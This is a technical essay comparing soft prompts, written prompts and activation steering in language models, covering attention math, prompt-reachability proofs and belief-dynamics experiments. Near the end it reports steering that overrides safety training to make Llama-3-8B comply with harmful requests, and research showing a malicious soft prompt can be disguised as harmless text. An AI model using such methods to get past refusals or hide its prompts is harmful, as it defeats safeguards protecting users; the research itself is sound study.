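A prefix might still have no effect if its values happened to match what the head would have returned anyway. Li and colleagues prove that this can't happen for every input. Their argument needs only an input of one token x. Leaving out bias terms, and with W_O for the matrix that maps the head's result back to the residual stream, the head returns W_O W_V x without a prefix. With one, it returns

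(1 − λ) W_O W_V x + λ W_O o_prompt

Since λ is positive, the two can be equal for every x only if W_O o_prompt = W_O W_V x for every x. But o_prompt is always an average of the same k value vectors, so W_O o_prompt is bounded, while W_O W_V x can grow without limit as the norm of x increases. The only exception is a head that ignores its input because W_O W_V is zero.

The theorem covers a network with one standard attention head. It excludes designs that already give each head somewhere to put unused attention, such as a learned "sink" or an extra 1 in the denominator of the softmax. It also doesn't rule out later layers of a full model cancelling the effect. Normalization in real models keeps x from growing without limit, so the last step of the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Even with normalization, a single prefix vector could be neutral only if the head returned the same output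 for every possible token.

A prefix can have almost no effect if its keys point away from all the queries that occur in practice. Its share of the attention then becomes tiny, and a computer may round it to zero. Shrinking the prompt's own numbers doesn't have the same result. In a LLaMA-type model without bias terms, a soft prompt of all zeros stays zero in every layer, so its keys and values are zero too. But a zero key still gives a score of exp(0) = 1. In the earlier example, where o_input = (1, 0) at both tokens and the review's scores added up to 4 and 49, one zero vector reduces the outputs to (0.8, 0) and (0.98, 0). Each further zero vector adds another 1 to the softmax denominator.

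### Adjusting the strength

In steering, α sets the strength of the intervention. Doubling it doubles the added vector, and a negative value reverses the vector's direction. The effect on the text need not be proportional, because later layers are nonlinear, so researchers have to search for a good value. Bao describes a common procedure that generates 10 responses at each of 14 strengths, or 140 responses per concept.

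Multiplying a soft prompt by a number c is a poor way to adjust its strength. Many models rescale each vector to a standard length before computing keys and values, so p and p/2 produce the same keys and values in the first layer. Halving the prompt matters only afterwards, when the layer adds its output to a shorter vector. The placeholder construction does make the strength adjustable, since a program can feed in e + α(p − e) and move α from 0 to 1. But at α = 0 the input still contains a row of full stops, which also receives attention, so setting α to 0 isn't equivalent to removing the prompt.

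A dial with a true zero has to act on attention itself. A program could multiply the scores at the prompt positions by a number t:

λ(t) = t·S_prompt / (t·S_prompt + S_input)

Setting t to 0 masks the prompt completely. If the model uses only the distances between positions, the review then gets exactly the activations it would have had without the prompt. In the earlier example, where S_prompt = 1 and S_input = 4, setting t to 0.5 lowers λ from 0.20 to 0.11, and setting it to 10 raises λ to 0.71. No positive t can raise λ above 1, so the head's output never goes beyond o_prompt. Steering has no such limit, and it also allows a negative α, which has no counterpart in scaling by t.

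LLaMA-Adapter, a 2023 relative of prefix tuning, builds a dial into the model. As Li and colleagues describe it, the head computes one softmax over the input and another over the prompt, and adds the results:

output = o_input + tanh(g) · o_prompt

The gate g is a trained number that starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. The input's attention weights stay exactly as they were, and a longer input doesn't dilute the prompt.

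Starting from an output of zero doesn't necessarily make a prompt work better. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) tested whether this explained why a cross-attention method outperformed a soft prompt of eight vectors. A soft prompt with the same kind of branch, whose output started at zero, scored slightly below the plain soft prompt and 6.6 points below the cross-attention method.

Written prompts have no zero setting either. Someone who finds "Write a glowing review:" too strong has to reword it or delete it, and every wording takes some attention. Soft prompts share this limit with written prompts, which supports the context view. But the limit comes from the shared softmax and has little to do with the prompt vectors themselves. LLaMA-Adapter also has trained prompt vectors that its tokens attend to, yet their effect can be set to exactly zero, as a steering vector's can. If adjustable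 strength were the mark of steering, LLaMA-Adapter would count as steering, even though the vector it adds depends on what each token attends to in the prompt.

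## The view that the line falls between text and free vectors

Another way to draw the line is by whether some text could have put the model in the same internal state, regardless of where the intervention enters the model or whether it adds positions. An activation is *prompt-reachable* if some hard prompt produces it in the unmodified model. Mishra and colleagues proved that steering almost always produces activations that are not prompt-reachable. On this view, an intervention counts as prompting if the activations it produces are prompt-reachable, and as steering otherwise.

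### A finite set of states

The smallest GPT-2 model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts at most 1,024 of them at a time, so it can receive about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different prompts. This number is enormous but finite. At any given layer, each prompt produces one vector at its last token. The reachable states are therefore separate points in a 768-dimensional space, and together they fill no volume. A random vector added to one of them almost surely lands in a gap, just as a random real number between 0 and 10 is almost surely not a whole number. ("Almost surely" means with probability one.)

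Mishra and colleagues add that their result also holds for prompts of unlimited length. The set of reachable states would then be countably infinite and still have zero volume, but the states might lie arbitrarily close together, as fractions do on a number line.

This argument covers only random vectors. Researchers compute most steering vectors from the model's own activations on real prompts, which could make a match more likely. For example, adding Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector at strength 1 to the activation for "Hate", at the same layer and position, gives exactly the activation for "Love", which a prompt can produce. Ruling out such matches in general takes a longer proof.

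### From distinct prompts to unreachable states

The proof starts from a result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They showed that, for a fixed prompt, each activation is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that the function's Taylor series at any point equals the function near that point. This requires smooth components, such as the GELU function used in GPT-2's MLPs. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, the polynomial x² − 4 is zero at only two points, so a random x almost surely misses both.

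For two different prompts s and s′, let r(s; Θ) and r(s′; Θ) be the last-token activations of a model with weights Θ, and let

h(Θ) = ‖r(s; Θ) − r(s′; Θ)‖²

The prompts collide when h is zero. To show that h is not zero everywhere, Nikolaou and colleagues need just one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the last tokens differ, they switch off the layers and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the first difference comes earlier, they make one attention head attend almost entirely to that position and copy its token. The weights that cause collisions therefore have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so a randomly initialized model almost surely has no collisions.

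Training preserves this property. Each gradient step is also an analytic map, and it almost surely does not move the randomly drawn weights into a set with no volume. Because there are finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once. The map from prompts to last-token states is therefore injective: no two prompts share a state. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models.

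Mishra and colleagues replace one of the two natural states with a steered one:

g(Θ) = ‖r′ − (r̃ + v)‖²

Here r′ is the natural state for a candidate prompt, and r̃ + v is the steered state for the original prompt. If v is random, setting it to zero gives back h, so g is not zero everywhere. If v is a difference in means, it is one average of activations minus another, so it is also an analytic function of the weights. For each way the two prompts can differ, Mishra and colleagues then construct weights that make g positive. The steered state therefore almost surely matches no natural state.

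The result for difference in means requires at least two prompts in each contrast set, which excludes the "Love" and "Hate" example. The prompts must also vary in length, and no position may hold the same token in every prompt of a set. Taken literally, the last condition fails for chat models, whose templates put the same tokens around every user message. The proof probably still holds, because tokens that both sets share cancel in the subtraction.

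An experimenter could still choose v so that the steered state at one position equals a natural state from another prompt. Mishra and colleagues proved that the two states almost surely differ at the next token, because the earlier text differs and the program adds the same v again. Their result depends on using the same vector at every position. A program that added a different vector at each position could turn a run on one text into a run on another.

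This argument treats activations as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. At 16 bits per entry, a 768-number state has at most about 10³⁶⁹⁹ possible values. There are more prompts than that, so some must share a last-token state. This doesn't make steered states reachable, but it means the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a running model. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem leaves out quantization, which is storing numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit version of one of their models gave similar experimental results.

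### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested three chat models with about a billion weights or fewer, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used two steering directions, one for refusing requests and one for a malicious persona, with 10 prompts for each.

The first test used an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues to try to recover prompts from activations. Because of the causal mask, the state at the first position depends only on the first token. The algorithm tries vocabulary tokens there until one reproduces the recorded state, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. With 10 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most a million trials, compared with 10⁵⁰ for trying every possible prompt.

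The algorithm recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. When Mishra and colleagues picked the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, even with strong steering. The model then gave its unsteered reply.

The failure at the first token was almost guaranteed, because that position has only one natural state per vocabulary token and the algorithm assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original. A longer prompt might match more closely.

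The second test allowed longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues put between 1 and 64 examples in front of the query, each pairing another query with a steered reply. They measured the straight-line distance between the natural activations with these examples and the steered activations without them. In the Llama model, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance barely rose. This test covered only the refusal direction, but Mishra and colleagues also cite it as evidence against the view that context and steering update the same beliefs.

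Total distance is a poor measure of whether examples act like steering. Suppose steering moves a state 5 units along v. The examples might move it 4 units in the same direction and 6 units at right angles to it, because they also bring in new topics and wording. The state would then be √(1² + 6²), or about 6.1, units from the steered state, farther than the 5 units it started at, even though the examples produced most of the shift along v. Measuring movement along v separately would distinguish this case from one in which the examples don't move the state along v at all.

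### Extending the argument to soft prompts

Mishra and colleagues exclude soft prompts from their theorem, though they report a brief trial in which fitted soft prefixes failed to reproduce steered replies. The counting argument extends to soft prompts in a few steps. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that activations are analytic in the input embeddings as well as in the weights. Take a trained model in which no two prompts collide, put a soft prompt p in front of a review x, and compare the result with any hard prompt s′:

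f(p) = ‖r(p, x) − r(s′)‖²

This function is analytic in p, and it isn't zero everywhere, because setting p to the embeddings of some other hard prompt would give a different state. The set of soft prompts that match s′ therefore has zero volume, and so does the union of these sets over the finitely many choices of s′. Almost every soft prompt therefore leaves the last token of the review in a state that no text produces. Gradient descent doesn't choose p at random, but if it starts from a random point, the reasoning about training steps probably still applies.

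Soft prompts therefore fall on the steering side of this line, even though later tokens attend to them as context. Drawing the line here also avoids the main problem with the intervention view, under which every written prompt counts as steering. If a program adds vectors to the embeddings of a row of full stops until they equal the embeddings of "Write a glowing review:", this still counts as prompting, because the resulting states are reachable by text.

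### Near misses

The line is sharp only because it requires an exact match. If a program adds a random vector of length 0.000001 to one activation, almost surely no text can produce the new state. But the reply will almost certainly stay the same, so it would be odd to call this steering.

Mishra and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in their tests. When a program processes several inputs together, rounding errors change the activations slightly, so even natural states did not match exactly. The researchers counted a token as a match if its distance was roughly a tenth of the runner-up's. Any practical version of the line needs a tolerance like this. They left measuring how close steered states come to natural ones for future work.

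Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) treat the mismatch as a matter of degree in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that three common kinds of intervention, including one based on mean differences, all moved activations away from the natural distribution. This can happen even when every coordinate of the new activation comes from a natural one. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

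Grant and colleagues call a shift harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if the next weight matrix W maps the shift v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh. They call a shift pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave unused. Such a shift can produce the expected behavior through an unnatural mechanism or change behavior in untested cases. Distance alone doesn't determine whether a shift is harmless or pernicious.

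Steering can also stay close to natural states by design. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) presents a method that moves activations along a curved surface fitted to natural ones, whereas ordinary steering moves them in a straight line. Because the surface is continuous, nearly all of its points are still states that no text prompt produces exactly. The exact criterion therefore can't distinguish this careful method from a crude one.

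Different states can also produce the same behavior. Zhu and Zhu's single-head result is an example of equal outputs from unequal states, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) tested the idea on whole models. Akar added a "reply in German" vector at four layers, on the chat-template tokens between the user's message and the reply, and recorded the resulting activations. A program then searched for a 20-token string that, when placed after the message, would bring the activations at those positions as close as possible to the recorded ones.

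The distance fell quickly and then leveled off above zero. Yet the strings made Gemma-2-2B reply in German to 87 percent of 30 English prompts, compared with 90 percent for the vector itself. On three other models, strings found in the same way succeeded on 97 to 100 percent of prompts. So even when text cannot reach a steered state exactly, it can produce a nearby state with almost the same effect, at least for a behavior that can also be requested in words.

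Free vectors still had an advantage over tokens. With a target built at half the steering strength, 20 soft vectors produced German replies to 97 percent of the prompts on Gemma, compared with 53 percent for 20 tokens. When Akar replaced each soft vector with its nearest vocabulary token, none of the replies were in German. At full strength, however, the soft vectors succeeded on only 70 percent of prompts on Qwen3-1.7B, because many replies were empty.

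### Text chosen by gradient search

Akar's strings are a hard case for this view. They count as prompts because every state they produce is reachable by definition, but the search fitted them to one model's weights, much as training fits a soft prompt.

The two procedures differ mainly in how they use the gradient. Soft prompt tuning uses it to move a vector a small distance. A token can only be swapped for another, so the token search uses the gradient to estimate which swaps would lower the loss, tries a sample of them, and keeps the best. *ADAPT* (2026) uses searches of this kind to find text that activates a chosen feature inside a model.

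*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) showed that strings found by search can often replace ordinary prompts. The "twin" of a prompt is a garbled string that gives the model's possible continuations similar probabilities. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories, in which the twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz".

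The twins' activations differ from those of natural prompts. Melamed and colleagues trained simple classifiers on last-token activations, and these identified the twins with high accuracy from only a few entries of the vector. Their accuracy was close to chance when both groups of prompts were natural.

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared human-written prompts with text strings found by automated search and with soft prompts. Both kinds of machine-made prompt produced different patterns of attention and activation from the human ones, even when the outputs were similar. This suggests a line between natural language and machine-made prompts, with searched strings on the same side as soft prompts.

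But these differences may not reflect a separate mechanism. When Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activation entries to zero, predictions changed about as much for ordinary prompts as for the twins in most layers.

Strings found by search can move between models, which is a practical reason to group them with text. *Prompts have evil twins* reports that the twins worked on a range of open and proprietary models. A soft prompt depends on one model's embedding space and won't fit a model of a different width.

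The transfer is uneven, though. Akar also fitted single strings to 20 prompts at once. The string for Qwen3-1.7B produced German replies to 95 percent of those prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 60 percent on Qwen3-4B. The string for Gemma-2-2B produced them for 65 percent on an older model of similar size and only 5 percent on a larger one. Sensitivity to word order varies too. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) summarizes earlier work in which shuffling the tokens harmed searched strings more than, less than, or about as much as ordinary prompts, depending on the model family.

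### What hard prompts can and can't do

If text forms its own category, it should have limits that free vectors don't share. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several limits that apply to both written and searched prompts.

A counting argument shows one limit of text prompts. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of 10 tokens and 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. Say a prompt succeeds if it gives the desired answer a probability of at least one half. For a fixed question, each prompt can then succeed for at most two answers, so for nearly all 20-token answers, no 10-token prompt succeeds.

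A free vector can specify far more than a token can, as Subramani and colleagues showed with vectors that make a model reproduce whole sentences. But a stored vector also holds a finite amount of information. A vector of 768 entries at 16 bits each holds 12,288 bits, about enough to specify 787 tokens. By this measure, a free vector differs from a token in how much information it can carry, and a long enough text can carry as much.

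Yu and colleagues also prove that hard prompts are incomplete. For certain sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to give every possible set of answers at a given level of loss, even if the prompt's length grows polynomially with the length of the answers. Earlier proofs show that soft prompts can make a transformer memorize any finite dataset, but Yu and colleagues caution that the settings differ because those proofs allow changes to the embedding layer. Soft prompts also have limits in an ordinary frozen model, and they failed at sorting and counting in experiments by Petrov and colleagues.

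Prompt length causes further problems. When the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's effect on the average loss per token fades. When the prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the model tends to give the same answer to any question with the same length and last token. A prompt whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers. The proofs rely on the prompt and input competing for attention. Soft prompts also compete with the input for attention, so these limits probably come more from the prompt's being part of the context than from its being text.

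Finding the best hard prompt of polynomial length is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, so no known efficient method always succeeds. But this result concerns the worst case, and its proof uses specially constructed transformers. A search can still find good prompts in practice, as Akar's did in 250 steps. Gradient descent on soft vectors avoids token swaps, but it doesn't guarantee the best result either.

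Yu and colleagues also bound how much a prompt's success rate can differ between a set of examples and new ones. The bound covers every prompt up to a given length at once, so it holds even for a prompt that a search picked after seeing the examples. For prompts of up to 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 184,000 examples. For a prompt that someone wrote before seeing the examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives the same guarantee with about 185.

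The larger figure is very pessimistic, since Akar's strings, fitted to 20 prompts, produced German replies to between 73 and 97 percent of 30 new prompts. Still, the two guarantees differ by a factor of about a thousand, even though both prompts are text. The difference comes entirely from fitting, which the line between text and free vectors does not reflect.

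## The view that prompts and steering vectors change the same beliefs

The fourth view starts from the model's answers, whereas the other three separate prompting from steering by what happens inside the model. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, prompts and steering vectors both work by changing a language model's degree of belief in various concepts. This degree of belief is a probability that researchers infer from the model's behavior. If a model gives a 30 percent probability to the answer a narcissist would give, they take its belief in the concept "narcissistic persona" to be 30 percent.

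Examples of narcissistic answers in the prompt raise this belief by adding evidence. Steering raises it by changing the prior, the belief before any evidence. If this is right, prompting and steering are two ways of changing the same belief.

### Why the two effects add

Let c be the target concept, c′ its absence, and x the examples in the prompt. Bayes' rule for odds is

p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

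The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second measures how much better the concept explains the examples than its absence does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which the researchers write as

log o(c|x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- o(c|x) is the odds on the left of Bayes' rule.
- b is the log of the prior odds without steering.
- m is the steering strength, which earlier formulas wrote as α.
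- a is the change in log odds per unit of steering.
- N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much evidence they carry.
- α is now a number between 0 and 1 that makes later examples count for less.

An ideal learner would get the same amount of evidence from every example, so the last term would be γN. Language models learn less from later examples, and earlier measurements had shown that the decline follows a power law. With α = 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence.

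The steering term depends on an assumption: at some layer, the log odds are a linear function of the residual stream h, of the form w·h plus a constant. Adding m times a steering vector v then gives

w·(h + mv) = w·h + m(w·v)

so a equals w·v. The shift is the same whatever text produced h. The researchers call it a change in the prior for this reason.

The belief itself is 1 / (1 + e^(−log o)). This function traces an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0 and 100 percent and steepest at 50 percent. Suppose b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 2:

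| Examples | Belief without steering | Belief with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |

Steering adds 2 to the log odds in every row. With no examples this makes almost no visible difference, but with 16 examples it raises the belief from 12 to 50 percent. A small change in either intervention can therefore switch the model's behavior abruptly if the log odds are already near zero. Setting them to exactly zero gives the number of examples at which the switch happens:

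N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the example, N* is 36 without steering and 16 with it.

### Fitting the equation to behavior

The equation makes three predictions. Belief should follow an S-curve as N^(1−α) grows. It should also follow an S-curve as the steering strength grows. Finally, the formula for N* should locate the boundary between the two behaviors for any combination of examples and steering.

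The researchers tested these predictions mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set concerned one persona: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, or convinced that life has no meaning. For each question, the model answered whether it would say a given statement. The researchers put up to 128 examples before the question, all answered in keeping with the persona, and added a difference-in-means vector at layer 12.

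For each persona, the researchers fitted the equation's four parameters, a, b, γ and α, to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. To test the equation, they repeatedly left out about three neighboring strengths, fitted it to the rest, and predicted the missing values. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 overall, with 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted a persona after only a few examples.

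These correlations probably overstate how accurate the predictions are, since many of the values lie on the flat parts of the curve, where prediction is easy. Predicting the switching point N* is a harder test. Its predicted and observed values correlated at 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

The equation also worked outside these personas. In one task, the model had to learn from examples that the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had swapped meanings, and the correlation was 0.96. For traits the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science, it was 0.87.

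Most of the omitted strengths lay between strengths the researchers had used for fitting, so the test shows that the equation interpolates well. The equation fails at large strengths. Answers drifted toward 50 percent, even after many examples, when the strength went beyond about 3 in either direction for the first three personas and 1.5 for the other two, whereas the equation predicts that they approach 0 or 100 percent. Steering had no clear effect on one further model, phi-4-mini. The equation also describes averages over 100 random sets of examples, so it gives little information about any single prompt.

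The assumption of a straight direction is also doubtful for concepts with more than two values. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports tests that moved Llama's activations from one weekday to another. When the activations moved in a straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Probability passed through the days in order when the activations instead followed a curve fitted to the model's normal activations. Straight-line steering can evidently produce answers that don't correspond to any belief the model would reach from text.

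### Is a soft prompt evidence or a new prior?

The belief-dynamics experiments used written examples and difference-in-means vectors, but not soft prompts. Under the theory, a soft prompt could count as evidence because it comes before the input, like a set of examples. It could also count as a change in the prior because it stays the same for every input, like a steering vector.

In textbook Bayesian reasoning, this choice makes no difference. If a soft prompt favors the concept by a fixed amount, whatever text follows, it adds a constant to the log odds, and that constant can go in either term. The same is true of a fixed written instruction such as "Write a glowing review:".

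A theoretical model in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* (Wei, Xie and Ma, 2021) shows how far this equivalence could extend. It assumes that text comes from a sequence of hidden states, each of which produces every token with a fixed probability. A token's embedding is the list of its probabilities under each state, and a soft prompt is a fake token whose embedding can be chosen freely during training.

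Suppose three states have prior probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. A fake token that the first state never produces, and that the other two always produce, changes these to 0, 60 and 40 percent. The token is formally evidence, but it reweights the states just as a new prior would. Wei and colleagues use this reweighting to prove that a soft prompt can remove states that don't matter for a task, so that a simple classifier can solve the task.

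The two readings make different predictions under the fitted equation, though not under textbook Bayes, because the equation gives later examples less weight. Suppose γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and a soft prompt adds 4 to the log odds when no examples follow it. If it acts as a new prior, it should still add 4 after any number of examples. If it acts as evidence worth 16 examples, it should add √25 − √9 = 2 when 9 real examples follow, and only about 0.7 when 128 do. An experiment that varied the number of examples after a soft prompt could therefore rule out the prior reading. A shrinking effect alone wouldn't establish that the soft prompt is evidence, because competition for attention would also shrink the effect as the context grows and λ falls.

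### One coin, two coins

A soft prompt may have much less freedom in real networks than Wei and colleagues assume. The coin-flip experiments in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* show some of the limits. The researchers trained two small networks, a one-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older design that reads its input one step at a time), to predict coin flips. Each training sequence had 100 flips of a coin whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

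A network trained in this way should approach the ideal Bayesian predictor, which here has a simple formula:

p(heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

A prompt is a sequence of flips placed before the real ones, and the predictor conditions on it as it does on any other data.

The first goal was to adapt the networks to a single coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time. The ideal prediction for this coin is 20 percent at every step. The researchers tried all 64 hard prompts of six flips, and none made the networks optimal, because six flips are too little evidence to hold the prediction near 20 percent. Under the formula, a prompt with one head in six flips gives 2/8, or 25 percent, which is close, but a run of four heads then moves the prediction to 6/12, or 50 percent.

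A soft prompt of six vectors did make both networks optimal. The researchers fitted it on sequences of 50 flips, and it still worked almost as well at 200. The soft prompt may put the network in a state much like the one it would reach after seeing 200 heads in 1,000 flips. The predicted chance of heads would then be 20.1 percent, and four heads in a row would raise it only to 20.4 percent. In theory, a long enough hard prompt could do the same.

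The soft prompt did more than supply strong ordinary evidence, though. The researchers also trained prefixes that could only blend or scale the embeddings of "heads" and "tails", and these did not work as well. The successful vectors could use all 128 dimensions of the embedding space, most of which real flips don't use. The two-token vocabulary exaggerates this advantage, because a language model has tens of thousands of tokens.

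The second goal was a mixture of two coins, with each sequence equally likely to come from a 20 percent coin or an 80 percent coin. An ideal predictor starts at 50 percent, moves close to 20 or 80 within a few flips, and stays there. No prefix achieved this, though soft prompts improved the predictions. Even 25 vectors were not enough. Full fine-tuning succeeded on both networks, and LoRA succeeded on the transformer.

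With the freedom that Wei and colleagues assume, the two-coin task would be easy, because a fake token that only the 20 and 80 percent coins can produce would remove every other coin from the prior and leave exactly the right mixture. The trained networks apparently cannot represent such evidence. Their activations varied mainly along two directions, which followed the number of flips and the ratio of heads to tails. No pair of head and tail counts describes the two-coin mixture. If the counts are small, the first few flips have a large effect, as they should, but the prediction keeps drifting afterward, and if they are large, the prediction hardly moves at all.

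The researchers prove the corresponding limit for an ideal predictor. If it starts from a uniform prior over coins, its beliefs after any sequence of flips have a single peak, so no hard prompt can leave it with two separate candidates. They note that the theory doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, because the vectors are not flips. But the trained networks failed on the same task, so what they learned in training seems to limit soft prompts too. The limit might not apply to every mixture in a large language model, whose training data are far more varied. The researchers also show that a prompt can bring an ideal predictor with a broad enough prior to any computable target, though the prompt may have to be very long.

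### Soft prompts on untrained networks

The same researchers fitted soft prompts to networks with random weights. With these prompts, the untrained transformer made nearly ideal predictions on the two-coin mixture and on coins with any probability of heads, but its performance fell quickly after 50 flips, the length used for fitting. The other prefixes had little effect, and the untrained LSTM barely responded to soft prompts.

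With a soft prompt in front, a network with random weights responded to new coin flips much as a Bayesian predictor would. This result is hard to explain if a soft prompt is only evidence. Evidence changes a belief by favoring one hypothesis over another, which requires the network to have learned how hypotheses relate to data. A network with random weights has not learned to connect a run of tails with a coin that favors tails, so it has no beliefs to update.

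The soft prompt must have produced this behavior by setting activations that made the random weights compute something useful. Attention may have contributed, because it averages information from earlier positions and so could yield a rough frequency of heads even with random weights. The LSTM has no attention, which might explain why it hardly responded. Calling the soft prompt a new prior doesn't explain the behavior either, since an untrained network has no prior to change.

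The experiment shows that fitting a soft prompt can find a solution that doesn't depend on learned beliefs, so good performance doesn't by itself establish that the prompt works as evidence. It does not show that soft prompts bypass learned beliefs in a trained language model. In the pretrained networks, the learned predictor clearly still mattered, because it generalized far beyond 50 flips.

### Equal behavior and different activations

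Mishra and colleagues call the belief account a useful abstraction but deny that prompting and steering are the same mechanism. They base this on the proof about unreachable states and on the Llama test, in which 32 or 64 examples often overcame the model's refusals but moved its activations away from the steered ones.

They also found a case in which the difference affects behavior. Forcing Llama-3-8B to begin its reply with "Here" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4 percent to 93 percent, and steering raised it to 99 percent. On a version of the model with additional safety training, forcing "Here" never worked, but steering still succeeded 91 percent of the time. The belief account can describe both models, since a, b and γ are fitted separately for each. But the nearly equal success rates on the first model did not indicate that further training would block one method and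 barely weaken the other.

Two written prompts can also produce different activations. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify sentences by emotion, giving them either an instruction or a set of examples. They measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the emotions in the models' activations. In the early and middle layers, examples made the emotions easier to separate at the tokens of the sentence itself, and the instruction did not. With five examples, accuracy on the task ranged from below 10 percent to about 60 percent depending on which examples they chose, while the separation at the last token stayed nearly the same. If different activations made two methods different in kind, instructions and examples couldn't both be prompting.

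A defender of the belief account can reply that it describes the model at a coarser level than its activations. The belief-dynamics researchers cite the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes from the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry it out. In their equation, the log odds depend only on the single number w·h. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so fixing that number leaves 4,095 free, and a steered state and a prompted state can be far apart and still express the same belief.

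This reply answers the objection from distance, but the belief account also makes a claim about activations, namely that examples and steering both change w·h. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rated, after each sentence, how happy, sad or angry the story was from 0 to 10. A linear function of the activations at layer 9 predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.9 points, even though the activations came from runs on the story alone, with no question about emotions. Steering also changed the ratings, including those for related emotions. For example, steering toward sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness.

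However, the directions that best predicted the ratings were poor steering vectors. When Bigelow and colleagues added one of them at a single layer, later layers cancelled its effect, and they had to add vectors across seven layers. Difference-in-means vectors worked at one layer. The derivation of the steering term assumes that the direction for reading a belief is also the direction for changing it. In this model the two directions were different, so a prompt and a steering vector can change the same rating without acting on the same internal variable.

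## Whether a fitted soft prompt works like a message the model reads

A written instruction has content that can be paraphrased. "Write a glowing review:" and "Praise everything about the meal:" lead to similar replies because they mean nearly the same thing. If a soft prompt also has content that can be paraphrased, a good English description of it should have much the same effect as the vectors. The soft prompt would then count as prompting, even though no text produces exactly the same activations. If no description works, the soft prompt is more like a steering vector, which changes behavior but has no content to paraphrase.

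Patel and colleagues say such a description should be *scrutable*, meaning a person can understand it, and *faithful*, meaning it captures what the vectors do. They test faithfulness partly by giving the model the text in place of the vectors and comparing its performance. Several later studies use a version of this test.

### Nearest words can mislead

The oldest way to put a soft prompt into words is to replace each vector with the nearest vocabulary token. Lester and colleagues tried this and found many tokens related to the task, but the string as a whole made little sense.

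Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can also be entirely wrong. They trained soft prompts for five text-classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, but added a second term to the loss:

loss = task loss + γ · (squared distance from the embeddings of a target text, divided by its length)

The target texts, 32 definitions of other tasks and 30 random sentences, had nothing to do with the tasks being tested. With γ set to 0.01, the prompts for classifying film reviews averaged 91.9 percent accuracy, compared with 92.4 percent without the extra term, and their nearest words overlapped 98 percent with the irrelevant text. On four of the five tasks, the overlap was at least 94 percent and the relative loss of accuracy was at most 2 percent. A prompt that classifies reviews could therefore look like the definition of an unrelated task, and Khashabi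 and colleagues warn that someone could make a malicious soft prompt look like harmless text.

Part of the explanation is geometric. Khashabi and colleagues chose the nearest word by dot product. If a vocabulary has two words, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), then the vectors (3, 2.9) and (3, −50) both map to the first word, although a model would probably process them very differently. Each word covers a large region of the space, so training can move a vector a long way without changing its nearest word. The prompts in this experiment didn't need to move far, because the extra term kept them close to the target text.

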